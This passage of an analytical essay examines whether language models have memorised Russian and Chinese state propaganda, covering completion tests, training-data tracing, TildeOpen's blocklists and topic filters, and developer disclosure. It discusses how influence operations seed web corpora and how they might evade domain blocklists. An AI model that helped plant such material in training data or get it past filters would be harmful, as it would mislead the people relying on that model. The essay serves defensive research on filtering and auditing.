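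*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses a test based on passages of 50 tokens. The model receives the first 25 tokens, then always picks the most probable next token. It passes the test if it produces the other 25 exactly. A looser version allows a set share of the ending to differ.

The test works only if long passages are too unpredictable to guess. A model whose first choice of token was right half the time would get 25 in a row right about once in 34 million attempts. In formulaic text, its first choice might be right nine times in ten, and it would then get all 25 right about 7 per cent of the time without having memorised anything. Long passages and details such as phone numbers are therefore better evidence of memorisation than short, conventional sentences.

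Base models suit the test better than chat models because they continue whatever text they receive, whereas a chat model may comment on the passage, translate it or refuse. *ParaPO* (2025) reports that instruction tuning cut the verbatim copying score of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.4 to 22.1 on web text and from 16.0 to 1.8 on books, even though the model had still been trained on those texts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also rarely gave exact continuations in the tests described in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025).

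### RT and CGTN texts in Llama 3.1

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models open to the public. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue.

| Text | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on "biolabs", January 2023 | at least 17 captures in 2023 | reproduced almost word for word |
| CGTN press release, March 2023 | full text | reproduced almost word for word |
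| Articles from "Reliable Russian News" | nearly 10,000 pages | not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news articles | pages without article text | not reproduced |

The RT article was almost certainly in Llama's training data, since no model could guess a whole article nearly word for word. Other Llama models have memorised much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes using the smaller Llama 3.1 70B to reconstruct a heavily memorised book from a single passage.

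The CGTN release advertised a documentary called "The Legacy of War", and the model still gave the right title when DFRLab changed the settings. The model also gave phone numbers and addresses from announcements by public relations firms linked to Glassbridge. A model can't guess a phone number, so these short answers are strong evidence of memorisation.

A model memorises individual texts, so its ability to recite an article depends on the number of copies of that article. This may explain the failure with "Reliable Russian News". If most of the site's 10,000 archived pages were different articles, each had only one or two captures, compared with at least 17 for the RT article. DFRLab doesn't report how many of the site's articles it tried. It concludes that Doppelgänger, the operation behind the site, has made "little progress in compromising LLMs", but the test shows only that Llama couldn't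 recite the articles DFRLab tried.

These tests do not cover the Pravda network itself, because it published most of its text after Llama 3.1's training cutoff in December 2023. Researchers could already test the same model for text from the group's older Russian-language sites, if Common Crawl collected enough of their pages.

### Chinese official phrases in commercial models

Waight and colleagues adapted the completion test to five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. Each model received the first half of a phrase and had to continue it.

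According to the companion page *Memorization Evidence*, a phrase counts as memorised if the edit distance (the number of characters to add, remove or change) is below 0.4 of the ending's length. In a 20-character ending, up to seven characters could be wrong. This is much looser than an exact match, so some of the successes may be good guesses.

The models completed between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the 1,000 state-media phrases, matching or exceeding their rates for general web text. The essay *The Register That Trained the Chatbots* gives about 9 per cent for Claude Opus, against 2 per cent for general phrases. It misstates another of the study's results, so these figures need some caution, although the 9 per cent figure fits the study's published range. If they are right, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since sampling error would be only about two percentage points either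 way.

Comparing the two sets is more informative than the completion rate alone because it accounts for the model's general skill at predicting Chinese. But it doesn't account for official Chinese being unusually predictable. If a model's first choice for each word were right nine times in ten, it would correctly complete about 35 per cent of ten-word endings without having memorised them. A better comparison would use sentences in the same official style that first appeared after the model's training ended. If the model completed those equally often, it would be predicting the style and not recalling particular texts. Even then, it must have learned the style from official wording somewhere in its training data.

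In 2026 the team repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models completed more phrases, and the models still completed state-media phrases more often than phrases from general web text. So the original result isn't limited to models that their developers have since retired.

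The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the team changed the test. They let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and instructed most of them to continue the text without comment. They also scored the best match anywhere in the answer, rather than only at the beginning. The team rescored the older models' answers in the same way, but longer answers still have more places where a match can occur. Newer models may also be better at predicting Chinese in general. Neither problem much affects the comparison between state-media and general phrases within one model, because the team tested both sets in the same way.

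### Where a memorised text came from

Completing a passage shows that a model has learned some wording, but not which page supplied it. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that each model could complete. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted passages. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the team also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the share still completed fell to about 1 per cent.

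A developer who blocks RT's address could still end up with a model that recites RT articles if copies on other sites remain in the corpus. Clone sites repost RT's articles as they appear, so Llama could have learned the "biolabs" article from one of them. It can't have come from a Pravda site on the day of publication, because the first of those sites opened later that year. The CGTN release may also have come from somewhere other than the Glassbridge domains, since DFRLab credits its image of the release to PR Newswire, a distribution service whose texts many sites carry. The phone numbers could have come from the companies' own websites.

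Most of the matching documents in CulturaX weren't from known government or news domains, so the Chinese phrases probably came mostly from reprints and reuse, and some perhaps from quotations. The RT article is less likely to have come from quotations, because a fact-check usually quotes a few sentences and Llama reproduced nearly the whole text.

It is also hard to tell why a trained model has memorised one text and not another. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, notes that a sentence may be memorised because it is simple or because it was repeated. DFRLab attributes the RT result to Common Crawl having captured the article many times. It could test this by comparing other RT articles of similar length that were captured once, five times and twenty times.

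### Why a failed completion proves little

Models given the opening of a training document usually do not reproduce the rest word for word. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models with published training data, the largest being the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 documents from its own training data and generated ten continuations per document. At most 0.52 per cent of the continuations were passages of 50 tokens or more that appeared in full in a training document.

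This criterion is strict, and a model with 405 billion parameters would probably memorise more. Every document in the test was in the training data, yet more than 99 per cent of the continuations failed. We therefore expect that most articles from "Reliable Russian News" would fail even if Llama had been trained on all of them.

A model can also learn a claim without memorising any sentence that states it. If it is trained on 100 reworded articles blaming Ukraine for an explosion, it may learn the accusation but be unable to complete any of the articles. Completion tests are therefore least sensitive to reworded propaganda, which is also the most likely to survive deduplication. A developer who uses these tests to check filtering could easily be misled.

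### Reciting a claim and agreeing with it

When DFRLab gave Llama the first sentence of the RT article, the most probable continuation was the rest of that article. The model could still answer a neutral question about laboratories in Ukraine by explaining that the allegation is false, especially if its training data included fact-checks. To find out, testers have to ask about the subject without using the propaganda's wording.

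Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of pairs. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that the result was no different from chance for questions that weren't about China.

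Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that a language model judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Yet *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, gives phrase completion rates of roughly 3 to 5 per cent for both Sonnet and GPT-4o. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but Sonnet and GPT-4o show that models with similar completion rates can differ considerably in how often the Chinese answer is more favourable.

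The gap between languages can also understate a slant. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese answer won only 59 per cent of the comparisons, and *Model Audit* explains that the model's English answers were already strongly favourable to China.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 other countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. The less free a country's media, the more often models described its government more favourably in that language than in English. Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 75 per cent of cases for the countries with the least free media and 54 per cent for those with the freest. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text exists in their languages and how much post-training developers do in those languages.

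### Tracing outputs to the training data

When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds passages of a model's output in its training data. Barmina and colleagues rebuilt the tool as an open program for large batches of text and describe how it works.

The program first finds every stretch of the output that occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the stretches with the rarest words (13 stretches for a 256-token output) and retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each one. It then joins overlapping stretches if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. The index for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus, covers about 6 trillion tokens and takes up 52 terabytes.

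A match between a model's output and the training data proves that the wording is in that data, which a completion test alone cannot do. But short matches are common even without any attempt at extraction. When Barmina and colleagues gave the models ordinary sentences that weren't in the training data, the longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when they used the openings of training documents.

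Tracing also works poorly once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Every new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared, so for longer passages the true source no longer came first in the results. Rewording a propaganda article would break up matches in the same way. If ten documents contain the same sentence, OLMoTrace can list them but can't determine which influenced the model.

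These tools would allow a good test of whether a model has memorised the Pravda network's articles. The model would need training data from well into 2025, because Common Crawl had collected almost nothing from the network's English site until late 2024. Researchers could first search the corpus for the network's distinctive machine translations of Telegram posts. They could then give the base model the openings of the articles they found and check whether it reproduced the odd wording. The model would probably fail to reproduce most of them simply because they appear only once or twice in the corpus. The researchers would therefore also need to test ordinary news articles with the same number of copies, and then ask the model neutral questions about the network's claims.

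## Removing propaganda on purpose: the TildeOpen model

Quality filters and deduplication remove propaganda only by accident. A developer can also look for it and remove it before training, as Tilde did for its model TildeOpen. Bergmanis and colleagues believe nobody had done this for a language model before, but this is hard to check because commercial developers rarely publish their blocklists.

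### What Tilde removed

Tilde combined public datasets such as CulturaX and FineWeb2 instead of crawling the web itself. Its staff examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language. They then used public blocklists and their own to remove the listed domains from the data in all 34 languages. The lists covered the Pravda network, Russian state outlets banned in the EU, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted.

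The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic. It used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "tank", "front" and "brigade". The method describes each document as a mixture of these groups, and Tilde presumably assigned each document to the group with the largest share. It then dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

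Bergmanis and colleagues justify this step by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a December 2022 law widened restrictions on speech about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so on these topics it mostly reflects the view the state permits. Bergmanis and colleagues did not filter other languages by topic because they consider the media in those languages pluralistic.

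That is doubtful for some of TildeOpen's languages. Li and colleagues attribute 7 per cent of the pages in Latin-script Serbian to state media, nearly all of it controlled by the government, compared with 1 per cent of the Russian pages. But opposing the government's foreign policy is not a crime in Serbia, so private Serbian sites can publish opposing views that Russian sites can't.

The topic filter also doesn't separate texts by which side they take. An exiled Russian newspaper's report on a massacre uses much the same words as the Russian defence ministry's denial, so the filter removes both. A propaganda article about unemployment in Germany would probably be in an economics cluster and stay in the training data.

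A filter that removes false and accurate articles at the same rate leaves the false share of the remaining Russian text unchanged. It can still help if it removes nearly all Russian text on the war, because the model then has to rely on what it learned in other languages. Waight and colleagues found that the influence of Chinese state media carried over to other languages, though more weakly. Nobody knows whether transfer between languages is strong enough to give good Russian answers about the war.

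### How much the blocklist changed

Bergmanis and colleagues don't report how many pages their blocklist removed. It probably removed few from the newer Pravda sites, because CulturaX predates them and FineWeb2 ends in April 2024, when Common Crawl had collected almost nothing from the English site. The group's older sites may have contributed more pages to these datasets. According to DFRLab, crimea-news.com has carried articles since March 2014, so its pages could have accumulated there for ten years, but it is unclear whether Tilde blocked the site.

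Tilde also dropped sources with "more than four subdomains" as likely spam, but on its own this rule would probably miss most Pravda pages. The network has used 140 subdomains, so the rule would remove it if it counted all the subdomains of a site. But it would then also remove Wikipedia, which has one for each language. The rule more likely applies to addresses with many parts, which most Pravda pages don't have.

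Bergmanis and colleagues describe removing restricted domains as a legal obligation. The obligation is clearest for outlets such as RT, because an EU regulation of March 2022 prohibits anyone from broadcasting or distributing their content. The Pravda network is instead subject to sanctions on its operator, Yevgeny Shevchenko, and his company Tigerweb, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced in *Russian hybrid threats*. Such sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid people in the EU to provide funds, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU puts sanctions on Russian individuals, entities over hybrid threats*. A ban on paying Tigerweb does not obviously forbid a developer to train a model on its pages, and it is uncertain whether training counts as distribution under the broadcasting ban. Blocking the network may therefore have been partly Tilde's own choice, as the topic filter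 certainly was.

### No test of the answers

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the strict Russian filter may have removed social and cultural detail, for example from forums. They also warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, because some will have passed the filters and the model has not been trained on human preferences.

TildeOpen's developers did not test whether the filtering changed the model's answers. They say the cost of training ruled out comparing differently trained versions, and that no standard test of political bias exists for most of the model's languages.

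A smaller comparison would take little compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. TildeOpen took about 1.5 million GPU hours for 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 2,500 GPU hours. Tilde could train two such models, one with the removed Russian documents and one without, for a third of one per cent of the GPU hours TildeOpen took. The team could compare them without a standard benchmark by writing pairs of opposing statements about the war in Russian, Latvian and Ukrainian and measuring which statement each model assigns a higher probability to, as Zhang and colleagues did with planted facts. TildeOpen shows that a small company can filter for propaganda, but without such a comparison we don't know what the filtering achieved.

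### New domains

NewsGuard makes the best-known objection to blocklists in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It argues that the network keeps adding domains, so a developer who blocked every existing site today could face new ones tomorrow. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AI companies a continuously updated list of domains used in foreign influence operations. But the network has added sites quickly. DFRLab found four new domains on one day in April 2024 and another 21 in August.

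In autumn 2024 the network became easier to block, because it redirected its country sites to subdomains of news-pravda.com. A developer who blocks that domain also blocks its German, NATO and Trump editions, along with any subdomain the network adds later. A year later the network still had one central domain with dozens of subdomains, according to *Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank.

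New domains are also a bigger problem for chatbots that search the web than for training data, because a chatbot can cite a site on the day it opens. Crawlers collect the pages in a training corpus months or years before training, so a developer can apply the newest list to all of them just before training begins. By then, researchers have had time to identify most of the domains, and the developer misses only those that nobody has discovered yet.

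The network could evade a blocklist by moving to a new domain, but it would probably get fewer pages into Common Crawl, which takes more pages from a domain when other sites link to it. A new domain would start with few such links. ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81 per cent treated the Pravda article as credible, while only 3 per cent explained that it came from an influence operation. The number of archived pages from the English Pravda site rose sharply in the same period, which supports the idea that the site's link rank had improved.

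A blocklist takes very little computing power to run, because the program only compares addresses. In its audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab recommends removing propaganda from archives before training, but expects smaller developers to be less likely to filter carefully. Tilde used a blocklist even though it is a small developer that relied on public data, so limited resources don't prevent a company from using one.

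### Copies and Wikipedia

NewsGuard's other, stronger objection is that blocking the network's sites leaves the originals and other copies in place. Tilde reduced this problem by also blocking Russian state outlets, but it could not list every site that reprints their material.

Tilde made these copies harder to find by removing the blocked domains before it looked for duplicates. Its deduplication program, Onion, marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have occurred earlier in the data. A copy of an RT article on an unlisted site therefore had no original to match. If Onion processed the blocked pages first, it would mark later copies as duplicates, and Tilde could delete both the originals and the copies. This would catch clones at unknown addresses, but it would also remove TASS reports that ordinary newspapers had reprinted, and sometimes the long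 quotations in a fact-check.

Neither method would remove a claim that someone had restated in their own words, as Wikipedia editors do. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of them, the Ukrainian 580 and the English 133. Even if a developer blocks every linked site, the Wikipedia sentences that rely on those sites stay in the training data. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight and are unlikely to block it.

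However, the study counted links, not false sentences. Most of the links lead to crimea-news.com, which predates the full-scale invasion by eight years, and many support biographies or accounts of local politics. An editor could use such a page for the date of a regional election. In the Ukrainian edition, many of the articles record Russian military losses, a subject the Kremlin tends to avoid. DFRLab sees signs of a coordinated effort in these patterns. ISD suggests a simpler explanation for links elsewhere on the web: the network publishes so much that writers looking for sources find it. The same could be true of Wikipedia's editors. To measure the effect on training data, researchers would have to read the sentences attached to the links and check how many repeat a false claim.

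Wikipedia's editors can also deal with the problem themselves. In December 2019 the English edition banned the use of two pro-Kremlin sites, News Front and SouthFront, as sources, and editors then removed most links to them, according to European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*. If editors also correct the sentences that relied on those links, every model trained on later copies of Wikipedia benefits.

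### Newspapers called Pravda

A careless blocklist can make the training data worse. "Pravda" means "truth" in Russian and is part of the names of many newspapers. A developer who blocked every web address containing the word would also remove the unrelated newspapers that probably inflated Brandizzi's count. One of them is Ukrainska Pravda, and removing it could leave a larger share of false claims in the remaining text about the war.

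The same rule would miss much of the network. DFRLab lists sites such as latvia-news.com and news-estonia.com, which publish in Russian, apparently for the Russian-speaking minorities of those countries. Developers therefore need a checked list of exact domains. They would have to decide separately whether to exclude Pravda.ru, because its owner supports Putin but the site does not belong to the network.

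### Who decides

Tilde relied largely on the decisions of EU institutions and regulators. One advantage is that outlets can challenge these decisions in court, as RT France did unsuccessfully in 2022. However, such lists cover only what one set of governments has chosen to restrict, and a company in Russia could use the same technique with its own government's list. According to Centrum.cz, Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers in Russian. The report doesn't say whether the training data was the cause.

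Li and colleagues' figures imply that blocking every outlet that researchers at State Media Monitor rate as controlled would remove more American pages from English FineWeb (about 9.2 million) than Russian ones (8.3 million). The American pages come from Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and their sister broadcasters. The ratings are useful for research, but they measure who controls an outlet rather than how often it publishes falsehoods.

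Another approach is to choose trusted text instead of removing bad text. Ukraine's digital ministry promotes Syaivo, a national model trained on verified Ukrainian data, as a way to depend less on outside sources (PSM7's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*). Someone still has to decide which data counts as verified, and Ukraine's government, which is at war, has a strong interest in that decision.

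### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Filters for specific content have worked well in another field. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small classifier to select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, did as well as before on unrelated tests, and remained hard to teach the subject even with 300 million tokens of the missing material. Anthropic reported a more modest result the same year. On questions about weapons of mass destruction, its filter reduced a model's advantage over guessing by about a third, without a noticeable loss elsewhere.

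Developers use these filters to keep the model ignorant of a subject, so they can delete every detailed text on it, true or false. Losing some harmless virology papers does little damage. But a chatbot has to answer questions about the war in Ukraine, so its developer must remove the false accounts and keep the accurate ones, which share most of their vocabulary. The classifier also has to distinguish a false claim from a fact-check that quotes it. Sometimes nobody knows yet which account is true, for example in the days after an explosion.

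Propaganda is also rare in most corpora, so a classifier would wrongly flag more pages than it correctly flags. Suppose one page in 10,000 is propaganda and a classifier judges 99.7 per cent of all pages correctly, the accuracy reported for the best propaganda classifiers under test conditions. In a million pages, it would find nearly all of the 100 propaganda pages and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, or 30 for each propaganda page it found. Many of those 3,000 would probably be accurate reports on the same subjects, which are the pages most useful for training the model.

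Tilde's topic filter resembles the first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' method, but it has no second stage. A developer could add one by using the topic clusters only to pick out the 5 per cent of Russian documents most likely to contain propaganda, and then having a classifier judge each document. The classifier would still make mistakes, but the developer could keep many of the reports by exiled journalists that Tilde's method deletes. Russian-speaking reviewers could check a sample of the classifier's decisions for much less than it costs to train the model.

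Filtering the training data also doesn't control what a model looks up. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a developer would need to block the network from the model's search results too.

### What other developers disclose

Large developers say little about whether they remove propaganda from training data. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five companies' models on claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The models spread or supported the claims in 16.6 per cent of cases, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. OpenAI replied that it has teams working against unreliable sources and covert influence operations. Anthropic said it has a team for foreign influence operations, and Mistral said it invests in detecting disinformation. Google and xAI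 had not commented when the report appeared.

None of these replies mentions filtering training data. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it filters harmful content, which could refer to training data, search results or finished answers. The companies may well filter for propaganda without announcing it, partly because a published list would help propaganda operators avoid the filters.

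The EU AI Act should make some of this visible, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, developers need to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they have crawled, by amount of content. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

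A large developer's list would probably include news-pravda.com if the developer crawled the site as Common Crawl did and did not block it. The site's 40,000 archived pages come to about 3,300 per monthly crawl. Common Crawl's July 2022 release averaged 83 pages per domain, so at most 2.5 per cent of its domains could have had 3,300 pages or more. A site of that size would be well within the top tenth. A list of 1,000 domains would probably include RIA Novosti, which had about 101,000 pages in one crawl, but news-pravda.com would be far too small to appear on it.

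If news-pravda.com is missing from a large developer's list, the developer may have blocked it, or its crawler may never have collected much from it. If RT, TASS and RIA Novosti are missing too while ordinary newspapers of similar size are present, a blocklist is the most likely explanation. Even then, the list would not show whether copies of these sites' articles were collected from other sites.

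Developers only have to name the large public datasets they use. A company like Tilde, which did not crawl the web itself, could name FineWeb2 without saying which domains it then removed. The template also asks for a general description of how illegal content was removed, and a developer that treats banned Russian outlets as illegal might mention them there. Bergmanis and colleagues' paper gives much more detail than the template requires, describing the blocklists, the topic filter and the reasons for both. If Tilde also published the list of blocked domains and the number of pages removed from each, other researchers could apply the list to newer data and measure what it removes.
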